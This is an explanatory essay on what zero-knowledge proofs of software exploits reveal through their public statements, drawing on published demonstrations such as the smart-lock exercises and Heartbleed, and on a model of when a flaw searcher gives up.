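# What a zero-knowledge proof of an exploit still discloses

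## What is a zero-knowledge proof of an exploit?

A zero-knowledge proof of an exploit is a cryptographic proof that someone has a working attack on a particular program, which others can check without seeing the attack. An exploit is an input crafted to make a program misbehave in an attacker's favour, for example by opening an electronic lock without the password. It relies on a vulnerability, which is a weakness in the code. The distinction matters because automated testing finds many vulnerabilities, but few ever become working exploits.

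The idea addresses an old problem with disclosing vulnerabilities. A researcher who finds a way into a widely used product can publish it, which may push the vendor to act but also gives the attack to anyone who wants to use it before a fix arrives. Publishing may also get her sued, according to *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Or she can tell only the vendor, but the vendor can then ignore the report while users remain unaware of the flaw, as Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues point out in *Cheesecloth* (2023).

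This problem is worse when money is involved, as in the bug bounty programmes that many companies run to pay outsiders for the flaws they report. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) describes distrust on both sides. The company suspects that the researcher is exaggerating, and the researcher worries that the company will see the exploit and then decide that it doesn't meet the criteria. The usual workaround is a video of the exploit doing something it shouldn't be able to do, such as launching the calculator on the target machine. This is weak evidence, because anyone can doctor a video and the footage can't establish that the machine was set up as the bounty required.

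Full disclosure means publishing everything about an attack immediately. Coordinated disclosure means reporting it privately to the vendor first and publishing after a delay, called the embargo. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the field regards both steps as good practice because the private report lets the vendor repair the flaw before attackers hear of it, and the later publication informs everyone affected. How long the embargo should last is still debated. With a zero-knowledge proof, the finder can instead announce the attack immediately and withhold the details. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Google did this with quantum circuits for attacking cryptocurrencies.

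### What the prover proves

The prover makes the proof, and anyone who checks it is a verifier. The statement is the public claim, and the witness is the secret that makes it true. In *Zero-knowledge proofs of software vulnerabilities*, Augot gives the statement informally: I know a flaw in this software, and here is what it does. A usable statement must be stricter, specifying an exact program P, a number of processor steps T, and a predicate, which is a public test that a run of P must pass to count as a successful attack. The witness is an input w such that running P on w for T steps passes the test.

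A proof system for such statements needs three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover who has a real witness will convince the verifier. Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

Soundness is proved for a design, but the software that implements it can still have bugs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) cites a forged withdrawal in September 2026 that cost the Payy protocol about $1.9 million. Payy's developers had written their own code correctly, but the underlying proof system had a bug. The paper also describes a subtler failure, in which a faulty compiler leads to a valid proof about a different program from the one the developers meant to write. This can happen because the proof covers the compiled program that ran.

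### How a proof can teach nothing

Ordinary proofs reveal more than they need to. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives the example of proving that a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. The obvious way to prove this is to show such a trip, but that also reveals the route to the verifier.

Cryptographers make "learns nothing" precise with an imaginary program called a simulator, which receives the statement but not the witness and never talks to the prover. A proof system is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier (including one that cheats) and every true statement, some simulator can produce conversations that no efficient test can tell apart from real ones. The verifier could have run the simulator itself, without the prover, so it learns nothing about the witness from the real conversation.

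*State of the Art Report* (2023) gives Schnorr's protocol as a simple example. The prover knows a secret x for which h = g^x, where g and h are public. Both belong to a group of large prime order q in which nobody knows a practical way to compute x from h. The prover picks a random r and sends a = g^r. The verifier replies with a random number c. The prover answers with z = r + cx (mod q), and the verifier checks that g^z = a · h^c.

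The simulator does this backwards. It picks c and z at random and only then computes a = g^z / h^c. The three numbers pass the check, they have the same distribution as in a real conversation, and x never entered into it. The real conversation still convinces the person taking part, because there the prover had to fix a before seeing c. (This simple simulator handles a verifier who picks c honestly; the full definition also demands one for verifiers who don't.)

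A proof meant for publication can't depend on a live verifier. Instead, the prover usually computes the challenge c by applying a hash function, which produces a digital fingerprint of its input, to what the prover has already fixed. The prover can't steer the result, and anyone can check the proof later. The definition of the simulator needs some adjustment for this case, but its aim stays the same.

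In the definition, the simulator is given the statement as input. Zero knowledge therefore protects the witness but does not limit what a reader can work out from the statement itself. This matters a great deal for exploits, and both 2023 papers acknowledge leaks of this kind.

### Existence and knowledge

In Schnorr's example, a suitable x exists for every h, so proving that one exists would be pointless. The prover has to show that she knows it. Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1986) already described zero-knowledge proofs as evidence both that a theorem is true and that the prover has a proof of it.

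Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, argued that the commonly cited definitions of what a machine "knows" were unsatisfactory and suggested a replacement. Roughly, a prover knows a witness if another program, the extractor, could compute the witness given full control of the prover. In Schnorr's protocol, the extractor lets the prover send a, collects the answer z to a challenge c, rewinds the prover to the moment after it sent a, and collects a second answer z′ to a different challenge c′. It can then compute the secret as x = (z − z′)/(c − c′), again mod q. A real verifier can't rewind the prover, which is why the secret stays safe in practice.

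For software, the two claims are very different. Few people would be surprised that some input breaks a large, complicated program, but it is news that a particular person has that input today, and bounties pay people for having it.

### A smart lock, step by step

Zero-knowledge proofs of exploits were possible in principle decades ago. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP covers the claims that a computer can check quickly once it has the right witness. The claim that an exploit exists fits this description because a computer can check the exploit by running the program. In practice, converting a real program's run into a form a proof system could handle took too much computation.

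Green and colleagues did this for Microcorruption, a free set of hacking exercises about a smart lock. The lock runs on the MSP430, a small processor common in low-power devices. Their proof for the exercise called Addis Ababa goes like this:

1. The lock's compiled program is public. So is the predicate: at some step of the run, the processor must make the system call UNLOCK, which opens the lock.
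2. The prover has a secret input. In this exercise the program mishandles formatting codes in the text a user types, and a suitable text can overwrite the piece of memory that records whether the password was correct.
3. The prover runs the program on the secret input in an emulator, which records the state of the processor at every step and every access to memory. The run takes 5,360 processor cycles.
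4. The prover's software assembles a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates without loops, that checks whether the recording is genuine and whether UNLOCK occurs in it.
5. The proof software combines the circuit and the secret recording into a proof, which anyone can check against the public program. Making it took 23 seconds and checking it took 17. The file came to 296 MB.

Most of the ingenuity is in the fourth step. The circuit has to confirm that each processor state follows from the one before, and it checks every transition with a model of the entire processor, even for a trivial instruction. Trail of Bits' *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* explains that a circuit with only the parts in use would leak information about the run.

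Memory is harder. If every step carried a copy of the memory, a run of 100 instructions on a machine with 50 MB would need a circuit of at least 5 GB. So the prover supplies a second list of the memory accesses, sorted by address, and the circuit sweeps through it once to confirm that each read returns the value last written there. A cheat might supply a sorted list from some other run. To rule that out, the circuit treats the entries of the two lists as numbers A₁, A₂, … and B₁, B₂, … and tests whether

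(A₁ − s)(A₂ − s)… = (B₁ − s)(B₂ − s)…

at a random point s, chosen after the prover has fixed both lists. If the lists hold the same entries in a different order, the products always agree. If they don't, the products agree only with small probability.

Choosing the predicate takes judgement. Microcorruption's designers had already defined UNLOCK as success, but most software has no such signal, and Green and colleagues warn that a proof of a badly chosen statement can be valid but meaningless. Their method also can't handle attacks that exploit the physical behaviour of memory chips or the hidden internals of a processor, because the circuit doesn't model either.

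Randomised defences also weaken the claim. Some programs shuffle their memory layout so that an attacker can't predict it, and on the MSP430 the layout depends on only 16 random bits. A prover working alone can keep trying layouts until the exploit works, so the published proof shows only that it works for at least one layout. If a live verifier picks the randomness after the prover has committed to the input, the proof shows that the exploit works on average.

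### The first demonstrations

Trail of Bits, a security company, announced its project with Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University in 2020, as part of a DARPA programme called SIEVE. They planned to start with the MSP430 and move on to x86, the far more complicated processor family in ordinary PCs. By April 2021 DARPA had reported two results. The Trail of Bits team had proved that it could open the smart lock, and a team led by the company Galois had proved in about eight minutes that GRIT, a tool that converts images for the Game Boy Advance, had a flaw. DARPA called this a "first-ever" capability, though Cuéllar and colleagues, who built the Galois system, credit a different system, BubbleRAM, with the first steps.

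The full papers followed in 2023. Cheesecloth, the Galois system, compiles source code for an invented processor that suits the proof machinery. It can therefore handle much larger programs, but it doesn't model real hardware as faithfully as Green and colleagues wanted. The largest case it handled was Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A client could send a server a short message, claim that it was long, and get back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and keys.

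| Target | Source | Steps in the run | Time to produce or run the proof | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addis Ababa (lock exercise) | Green and colleagues | 5,360 | 23 seconds | 296 MB |
| Vladivostok (lock exercise) | Green and colleagues | 50,823 | 7.6 minutes | 6 GB |
| GRIT | Cuéllar and colleagues | about 5,000 | 2.7 minutes | 416 MB |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Cuéllar and colleagues | about 79,000 | 70 minutes | 10 GB |
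| OpenSSL (Heartbleed) | Cuéllar and colleagues | 1.3 million | 23.7 hours | 203 GB |

The two teams used different machines and different kinds of proof, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. For Heartbleed, Cuéllar and colleagues also give higher figures elsewhere in their paper, about 37 hours and 460 GB. Either way, the resources needed are acceptable for a serious flaw. They grow with the length of the run, though, and a Galois engineer says in *Introducing Cheesecloth* that directly verifying ten trillion cycles would take decades or even centuries.

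None of these targets held a real secret. The lock exercises are a public training course, and the flaws in GRIT, FFmpeg and OpenSSL were all known before anyone produced proofs of exploits for them. That was a sensible way to test the technique, but nobody was trying to discover the hidden input, and no vendor had to decide how to respond to a proof. The demonstrations are therefore evidence of whether such proofs are feasible and what resources they require, and of very little else.

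Others have since applied the idea to smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. RISC Zero's *Revolutionizing DeFi Security* promotes a tool for proving that some transaction would put a contract in a bad state. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a version that makes public only fingerprints of the blockchain's state before and after the attack.

### What the proofs were for

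Green and colleagues had three uses in mind, the first of which is bargaining. A researcher responds to a bounty with a proof, the sponsor checks it, and the two sides agree on a reward. The money goes into escrow until the researcher hands over the exploit, so neither side has to trust the other's word about what the exploit can do.

The second applies when the vendor has no bounty programme and won't pay for the bug. The researcher posts the proof on a public website to warn users that their systems are at risk. Green and colleagues expect responsible users to start moving to other products, which puts pressure on the vendor to pay and fix the flaw.

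The third is a warning about software that nobody maintains or devices that can't take updates. There is no vendor to press for a fix, so the proof gives users a trustworthy reason to stop using the product. Those who can't stop could pool their money and hire the researchers to write a patch.

The second and third uses make the proof visible to everyone, including attackers. Green and colleagues defend this by arguing that their techniques don't make it any easier for attackers to discover or exploit vulnerabilities.

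## What does the proved statement tell everyone who reads it?

Attackers can read the proved statement, since nobody can check a proof without it, although Green and colleagues are right that the proof itself doesn't reveal the exploit to them. Even DARPA's short announcement of the smart-lock result (2021) gives the device, the processor and the effect of the attack, and the statement behind the proof is far more specific.

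A variant of Schnorr's protocol shows how a secret can leak this way. Suppose everyone knows that the secret x is a whole number between 1 and 1,000. A reader can compute g^1, g^2, g^3 and so on until one of them equals h, which takes at most 1,000 attempts. The protocol is still zero-knowledge, because the simulator works exactly as before. The reader can find x without the proof, because h and the range were already public.

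The same goes for exploits, except that there are usually too many possible inputs to try one by one. A searcher, meaning anyone who wants to find the hidden attack or another that works as well, has to narrow the search first, and each field of the statement can help. The prover can leave some fields vague, but others have to be precise or the proof means nothing.

### The target and its environment

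The statement has to identify the exact program the prover exploited. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* points out that a proof not tied to a particular program shows only that some self-consistent sequence of instructions ran. With such a proof, the prover could have exploited a broken program she wrote herself. Identifying the program also tells anyone looking for the exploit which file to study.

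The version named in the statement can also help someone searching for the flaw. The Heartbleed proof was about OpenSSL 1.0.1f, but the flaw had been in every version since 1.0.1, so the version number alone doesn't reveal which release introduced it. If the finder also announced that versions before 1.0.1 were safe, a searcher could read just the code that 1.0.1 had added or changed.

A prover could hide which program is vulnerable by listing several and proving that at least one of them is. Cuéllar and colleagues mention an earlier protocol, Stack, that handles such "one of many" claims efficiently, although its developers tested it only on snippets of at most 50 lines. The proof would still show that a vulnerability exists, but it would worry the users of every program on the list, and no vendor would know whether its own product was vulnerable.

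The environment covers the settings, libraries and defences in force during the run. In Cheesecloth, the prover and verifier agree on which inputs are secret and treat the rest, such as ordinary configuration options, as public. The software can then run the program once outside the proof, up to the first use of the secret input, and start proving from there. For OpenSSL, this cut the run to be proved from 25 million steps to 1.3 million. Because the attack works in the public configuration, a searcher can ignore any feature that configuration switches off. The searcher also learns that the leak happens within 1.3 million steps of the first use of the secret input, which is a much tighter limit than 25 million steps from the start.

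When a program uses exceptions, a mechanism for handling errors, a valid Cheesecloth proof also reveals that the attack never throws one. Cheesecloth can't translate exceptions, so it replaces each exception-handling instruction with a trap that invalidates the run. Someone searching for the attack can therefore skip all the code that deals with exceptions. Cuéllar and colleagues warn provers to be careful with these traps.

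The defences specified in the statement narrow down the techniques the attack could use. If the statement specifies a processor that won't run instructions stored as data, an attacker can't send code and have the processor run it, so the attack must do something else, such as reusing code already in the program. Leaving the defences out of the statement would hide that clue, but it would also let the prover switch them all off, and readers couldn't tell whether the attack works on the product as shipped.

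Cheesecloth already lets the prover choose where in memory the program puts its data so that the error shows up. That is enough to prove that the error exists, but not that anyone could exploit it on a real server.

### Where the attacker's input enters

In the smart-lock proofs of Green and colleagues, the prover loads her secret input into a special memory bank before the program starts. The program can fetch it only through a system call named GETS, which reads typed text. Someone searching for the exploit can therefore start at each GETS call and follow the text from there, skipping code that the text never influences.

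This field can't be left unrestricted. If the prover could write anywhere in the lock's memory, she could overwrite the record of whether the password was correct, and the proof would show nothing of interest. A broad description such as "messages from the network" would still be meaningful, as long as outsiders can send such messages.

The FFmpeg proof shows how easily a prover can overlook this field. Cuéllar and colleagues write that the only facts revealed about their malicious GIF file are that it makes the program access memory outside an array's bounds and does so within 76,000 steps. This leaves out what readers can learn from the program. Both sides have to compile the same public code, in this case a module of about 24,000 instructions that calls FFmpeg's video decoder. The researchers had also split the code by hand to match the stages of processing a GIF. Anyone who read it would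 presumably guess that the secret file was a GIF and ignore the code for other formats. The flaw was in a function that copies GIF frames from one buffer to another, so this guess would have greatly narrowed the search.

### What counts as success

A predicate can describe either the effect of an attack or the kind of flaw behind it. Green and colleagues chose effects. Their simplest example is that the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, reaches a value the verifier chose. An attacker who can do that can probably run any code. Other predicates are that the program makes a forbidden system call, or that a call for the current user's identity returns 0, meaning the administrator. *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* (Perez, Hennenfent and colleagues, 2021) lists similar tests, including turning on a camera or a microphone.

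Cheesecloth instead takes a setting for the class of vulnerability, such as a memory error or a data leak. This is more useful to a searcher, who can pick a tool designed for that class. The statement still needn't specify which of four kinds of memory error occurred, because Cheesecloth raises the same flag for all four.

A predicate about effects is better evidence of danger than one about a memory error, because many memory errors never lead to a working attack. It also discloses less about the flaw. For example, Green and colleagues' benchmarks cover six kinds of weakness, but every proof has the same predicate, that the lock's UNLOCK call occurs.

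A predicate can also be too vague. A smart-contract proof that published only fingerprints of the blockchain's state before and after would show little, since an ordinary payment also changes that state. The statement has to include what is wrong with the final state, for example that the contract has lost its funds.

The Heartbleed predicate is unusually informative, even before a reader considers any technical detail. To define a leak, Cuéllar and colleagues marked the password in OpenSSL's login code as sensitive and the function that writes to the network as an output. In the run they proved, the server first handles a public login and then a secret request, and the password from the login goes out over a different connection.

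The way they tested for the leak reveals more. They ran the server once and labelled each piece of data with the connection it belonged to. Running it twice with different passwords and showing that the output differs is more direct, but doubles the work. Copied data keeps its label, while the result of arithmetic on labelled data is labelled "unknown". Once the program has made a decision based on secret data or written to a secret address, everything it computes afterwards is also labelled "unknown". The predicate counts a leak only if data sent on one connection still has another connection's label.

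This made the circuit 30.6% smaller than the two-run method, but a valid proof now shows that the password reached the network only through copying, loading and storing. Someone looking for the flaw can rule out subtler leaks, such as a reply that depends on whether the password starts with a particular letter, and concentrate on code that copies too much memory into a reply, as happened in Heartbleed.

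Cuéllar and colleagues acknowledge that the statement reveals the types of instructions involved, but say it gives "no direct indication" that heartbeat requests are involved. A heartbeat request, which normally checks that the other side is still responding, is the message that triggers Heartbleed. Their claim is true, but someone searching for the bug who listed the places where OpenSSL copies data into a reply would have found the heartbeat code.

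### How long the run takes

Green and colleagues make no attempt to hide the number of processor steps, which they call a standard relaxation in earlier work. The verifier needs this number to build the circuit. Their benchmarks show how much it reveals on its own:

| Weakness | Exercises | Steps in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Password stored in the program | New Orleans | 2,392 |
| Buffer overflow | Cusco, Hanoi | 5,178 and 6,199 |
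| Mishandled formatting codes | Addis Ababa, Novosibirsk | 5,360 and 19,833 |
| Bypass of a stack cookie (a value that exposes overflows) | Johannesburg | 6,311 |
| Code injection through a faulty copy | Montevideo, Santa Cruz | 6,676 and 12,835 |
| Bypass of a randomised memory layout | Vladivostok | 50,823 |

Five of the nine runs take between 5,000 and 7,000 steps and involve four different weaknesses, so nobody could identify the weakness from the step count alone.

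But searchers also have the program. They can run it in an emulator, find the fewest steps needed to reach each part, and rule out any part that needs more steps than the published count. They learn more if that count is exact than if it is an upper limit. Green and colleagues' emulator stops as soon as the lock opens, so unless the prover adds steps, the published count is the attack's exact length. The count also depends on the length of the secret text, because the program reads the text one byte at a time.

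The prover can pad the run with extra steps to hide its true length, but this makes the proof slower to produce and larger. Padding Addis Ababa to the length of Vladivostok, for example, would make the proof about 20 times as slow to produce and 20 times as large.

Omitting the number of steps from the announcement would do little to hide it, because anyone with the proof file can estimate it from the file's size. The abstract of the 2021 talk *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* says that proving time and proof size grow in proportion to the number of steps, and gives the example of an 85 MB proof for a run of 1,000 instructions. The estimate may be rough, though, since the published benchmarks show proofs of almost the same size for New Orleans and Addis Ababa, although one run is more than twice as long as the other.

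Other proof systems reveal more than the total. Pantry and Buffet, two earlier tools, publish an upper limit on the number of times each loop repeats. A loop with a strangely high limit is an obvious place to look for the vulnerability. Google also acknowledged two leaks in its own proof, and a later section describes them.

### What Cheesecloth reveals about the code that ran

The most revealing design that Cuéllar and colleagues discuss is vRAM, which includes only the circuitry for the instruction that runs at each step. Its circuits are much smaller than general-purpose ones, but they disclose the whole sequence of instructions, from which a verifier could easily work out where the vulnerable code is.

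Cheesecloth tries to get some of the same savings without this leak. It divides the program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code that always run from beginning to end, and builds small dedicated circuits for them. Each circuit handles one known place in the program, so it can omit everything the block doesn't use. The paper's abstract describes this as "selectively revealing information about executed control segments", which sounds like a serious disclosure for an exploit.

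The design in the body of the paper reveals less than that. The public can see which blocks have dedicated circuits and how many copies of each there are. Cheesecloth chooses these by analysing the program without looking at the exploit, so a searcher could produce the same list from the public code, and a block can appear in the proof without ever running. The order in which the run visits the blocks stays secret. A routing network passes the processor's state from one circuit to the next, and the prover's instructions to this network are part of the witness. If the run needs a block more often than the analysis predicted, larger general-purpose circuits take over, and the routing hides this too.

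Cuéllar and colleagues measured what this technique saves in multiplication gates, not in time. All three of their proofs ran at about 2 million gates per second, however, so it is possible to estimate the time:

| Target | Gates without the technique | Gates with it | Reduction | Estimated time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 548 million | 324 million | 41% | 2 minutes |
| FFmpeg | 9.3 billion | 8.4 billion | 10% | 7 minutes |
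| OpenSSL | 170 billion | 160 billion | 6% | 1.6 hours |

The savings are modest for the two large programs, and neither proof shows which blocks ran. For FFmpeg, what a searcher learns comes from the public module, the predicate and the step limit. For Heartbleed, it comes from the choice of sensitive data, the labelling method, the step limit and an upper bound on the length of the malicious request. Cuéllar and colleagues call for a formal framework to analyse such leaks but leave developing it to future work.

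### Who has the attack, and since when

The mathematics of a proof needn't include a date, but publishing the proof normally gives it one. Searchers can infer from the date that the attack needs no technique or tool that appeared later. A prover could withhold the date without weakening the proof, but users would then have more trouble judging whether the warning was still current, particularly if the vendor had since released new versions.

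The proof file also doesn't have to identify the prover. Green and colleagues chose proofs that anyone can check from a file, partly because a researcher may not want strangers connecting to the computer that holds the exploit. If she signs the file, people looking for the exploit can look at her earlier work and guess which methods she used.

The prover can't leave out the claim that someone has the attack, since the point of the proof is to show this. Readers therefore learn that the program is unsafe under the stated conditions and that someone is able to exploit the flaw.

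### An invented example

Suppose a hypothetical program has 40 modules and, before the announcement, a searcher thinks each is equally likely to contain the flaw. Uncertainty among n equally likely options is usually measured as log₂ n bits, so the searcher starts with log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits of uncertainty.

The statement specifies that the attack arrives as a network message, and only 15 modules handle those, which leaves 3.9 bits of uncertainty. The searcher then runs the program and finds that it can reach only 6 of the 15 within the published step limit, which reduces the uncertainty to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. A searcher who inspects modules in random order would have needed to inspect 20.5 on average to reach the right one, and now needs to inspect 3.5.

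This search works even if the proof is perfectly zero-knowledge, because the searcher used only the statement and the public program. The statement saves much less work if the searcher already suspected those six modules because of earlier bugs. The work saved by each field also can't simply be added together. If the predicate specifies a memory error and all six modules handle memory in risky ways, the predicate rules out nothing further.

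These bits also measure only uncertainty about the flaw's location. After finding the right module, the searcher still has to find the flaw within it and turn it into a working attack, which may be harder than finding the module.

### When the exploit is easy to find

The New Orleans exercise is an extreme case because the password is in the public program file, where anyone can look it up. Green and colleagues' proof, which hides that password, takes 22 seconds to make and occupies 295 MB.

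This doesn't violate the definition of zero knowledge. If a quick search of the program always finds the one input that works, the prover could even send that input openly and the proof would still be zero-knowledge, because the simulator could run the same search and produce the same message. The definition doesn't guarantee that finding the exploit from the statement is difficult, let alone that it will take a certain number of months.

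A searcher can use any input that satisfies the predicate, not just the prover's exploit, so the secret is only as safe as the easiest attack that fits the statement. This is a particular problem for a program like FFmpeg, which Cuéllar and colleagues describe as "plagued by vulnerabilities" in its handling of memory. If the predicate requires only a memory error, a searcher might satisfy it by fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing rarely produces a working exploit, so a predicate that requires control of the program counter is considerably harder to satisfy.

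## Why does knowing that an attack exists make it easier to find?

Someone who searches a program for flaws usually doesn't know whether it has any she can use. She might spend months on it, find nothing, and still not know whether she missed a flaw or there was none to find. A proof of an exploit removes that doubt. This certainty is separate from guidance, the help that the statement's details give her in deciding where to look. A public proof also prompts people who had never thought of attacking the program to start searching.

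Each effect can occur without the others. If a trusted friend tells one expert that a browser has an exploitable flaw somewhere, the expert gains certainty but hardly any guidance, and nobody else gives the browser more attention. A remark that any flaw would probably be in the image decoder gives guidance without certainty. A company that doubles its bounties attracts attention without revealing whether there is anything to find. A published proof usually has all three effects, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one led someone to the attack.

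### Wiener on the atomic bomb

The argument about certainty predates zero-knowledge proofs. The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied it to the atomic bomb in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He argued that the most important thing a codebreaker can know is that the message isn't gibberish, and that codemakers sometimes mix in meaningless text to confuse her. He thought of science as decoding nature, so a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". He concluded that the one atomic secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible. Once that was public, scientists anywhere could repeat the work within a few years.

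Someone who only wanted to slow attackers down could announce flaws that don't exist, and attackers would waste time looking for them. But if an announcement comes with a zero-knowledge proof, readers can rule out a bluff, because the proof shows that the flaw exists.

Wiener's fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and he offers no measurements, but the German physicists' reaction to Hiroshima is at least suggestive. By 1941 Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in Germany's nuclear programme, had concluded that a bomb was feasible in principle but would take many years. According to Gottstein, he thought it was beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' too. When the news came in August 1945, the British were holding him and nine colleagues at Farm Hall. *Bomb Apologetics* describes them as astounded, because they had believed themselves far ahead of the Allies.

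That day, Heisenberg explained the bomb to his colleague Otto Hahn with a rough model that required a sphere of uranium 54 centimetres in radius, weighing tons. Eight days later, in a lecture, he used a different method that put the radius at 6.2 centimetres, which meant several hundred times less uranium.

This fits Wiener's argument, although Heisenberg already believed that a bomb was possible in principle. He learned that someone had managed to build one during the war, and a proof of an exploit conveys the same kind of news. Heisenberg also had a new reason to do the calculation carefully, so attention may explain his improvement just as well as certainty does.

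### Dantzig's homework

George Dantzig, who later invented linear programming, a standard method for solving planning problems, is the usual example of how it helps to be certain that a problem has a solution. In Albers and Reid's *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (1986), he recalls arriving late to a class given by the statistician Jerzy Neyman during his first year at Berkeley. He took two problems on the blackboard for homework, and a few days later he apologised to Neyman for being slow, since they "seemed to be a little harder to do than usual". About six weeks later, Neyman banged on his door early one Sunday morning, wanting to send one of the solutions off for publication. Both problems had been famous and unsolved. *George B. Dantzig*, Cottle's 2024 memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, tells essentially the same story.

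The story is true, but its moral came from a minister who sat next to Dantzig on a plane, heard the story from him, and used it in a sermon about positive thinking. The sermon claimed that Dantzig would probably have become discouraged and failed if he had known the problems were unsolved, which nobody can check. Elsewhere in the interview, Dantzig credits his analytical power mainly to the more than ten thousand geometry problems his father had given him.

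The example also differs from a proof of an exploit in what Dantzig believed. One of his solutions became a 1940 paper on the *nonexistence* of a certain kind of statistical test, according to the title Cottle gives, so knowing that the thing he was looking for existed can't have helped him. He believed that a student could settle the question with the methods of the course, which is much more encouraging. A proof of an exploit doesn't assure a searcher that her own methods are enough to find it.

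People also rediscover things without knowing that someone has already found them. Around 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald was about to publish a paper when someone pointed out that its main result was the same as Dantzig's second solution. Wiener describes an integral equation that arose in his own wartime work and in two unrelated military projects. Secrecy kept the projects from sharing the solution, so all three had to find it independently, which he thought wasted at least six months to a year. Any estimate of what a proof discloses has to allow for people who would have found the attack anyway.

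### Bostrom's hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) names several of these dangers. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, when a capable developer can work out the details. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible sometimes makes others more likely to replicate it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an idea, even if it is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary who wants to do harm has countless options and so faces a "vast search task". Pointing out the promising options makes that search much easier.

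In these terms, an exploit is dangerous data, and a zero-knowledge proof keeps that data secret. The proof does nothing about the other two hazards and may make the attention hazard worse. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable, and publishing a proof that one has a secret is an unusually conspicuous way to conceal it. Craig Gidney, a co-author of Google's 2026 proof, later made similar arguments against such proofs in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), citing Dantzig.

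Bostrom catalogues the harms and says he isn't trying to determine how common or serious they are. Working out how long a rational searcher would keep looking helps show when certainty that an attack exists matters.

### When a searcher gives up

Suppose a searcher thinks that a flaw exists with probability p. If it does, she finds it at a constant rate of r per week, so the chance that she still hasn't found it after t weeks is e^(−rt). The flaw is worth V to her and each week of searching costs c. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) makes the same assumptions about firms trying to develop a technology without knowing whether it is feasible.

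Every week without success makes it less likely that there is a flaw. By Bayes' rule, her belief after t weeks is

q(t) = p·e^(−rt) / (p·e^(−rt) + 1 − p)

During the next short period dt, she has a chance of q·r·dt of gaining V, and she pays c·dt. Searching is therefore worthwhile as long as q·r·V is greater than c, and she stops when her belief falls to

q\* = c/(rV)

She doesn't need to plan further ahead than this, because her belief only goes down, so if searching isn't worthwhile today, it won't be tomorrow either.

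To find out when she stops, it is easier to use odds. The odds that the flaw exists start at p/(1 − p) and shrink by a factor of e^(−rt). Setting them equal to q\*/(1 − q\*) and solving for t gives

t\* = (1/r) ln[(p/(1 − p)) · ((1 − q\*)/q\*)]

If this is zero or negative, she never starts searching. The formula matches Song and Zhao's numerical example for a firm without competitors. With r = 1, V = 1.2 and p = 0.8, both give a search of 0.693 time units when c is 0.8 and 2.996 when c is 0.2.

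Suppose that r is 0.1 a week, so that finding an existing flaw takes ten weeks on average, and that V is $100,000 and c is $2,000. Then q\* is 0.2. A searcher who starts at p = 0.5 gives up after about 14 weeks without success. If the flaw exists, she has a 75% chance of finding it in that time. A searcher whose initial p is 0.2 is already at the threshold, so she never starts.

A proof makes both searchers certain that the attack exists, so neither has a reason to stop before finding it. Each can expect to spend $20,000 and make a profit of $80,000. Without the proof, the more optimistic searcher expected a profit of only about $16,000, because half the time she would have spent 14 weeks looking for an attack that didn't exist.

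In this model, knowing that an attack exists can keep someone searching longer, but it doesn't make the search faster. The optimistic searcher would have worked through the first 14 weeks anyway, with the same chance of success each week, so the proof only matters to her after that, when she would otherwise have given up. For the pessimistic searcher, it matters from the first day.

In Song and Zhao's model, firms take this effect into account. A firm that solves the problem early announces it and collects the reward, but one that solves it late keeps quiet because an announcement would help a rival that was about to quit. Announcing also discloses the solution, so it reveals more than a zero-knowledge proof would. But Song and Zhao also discuss a 1991 model by Choi in which a firm's success helps its rival just by showing that the problem is easier than feared.

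If the statement also guides the search, so that a searcher works twice as fast, r rises to 0.2 and q\* falls to 0.1. Even someone who still put the chance of a flaw at 0.2 would then search for four weeks and, if the flaw existed, would have a 56% chance of finding it. If she were also certain that the flaw existed, she would search until she found it, which would take five weeks on average.

Attention increases the number of searchers. If ten people search independently, each with r = 0.1, the first discovery will take one week on average. In practice, the gain would be smaller because many of them would try the same tools on the same code. Attention might also raise V, if solving a famous puzzle brings prestige.

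### Doubt in the laboratory

Experiments on visual search somewhat support the idea that doubt affects how people search more than their ability to search. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and the experimenters vary how often one is present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30% when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%.

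*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say there was no target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. The effect was larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. A bug hunter gets similar feedback whenever a promising lead turns out to be harmless.

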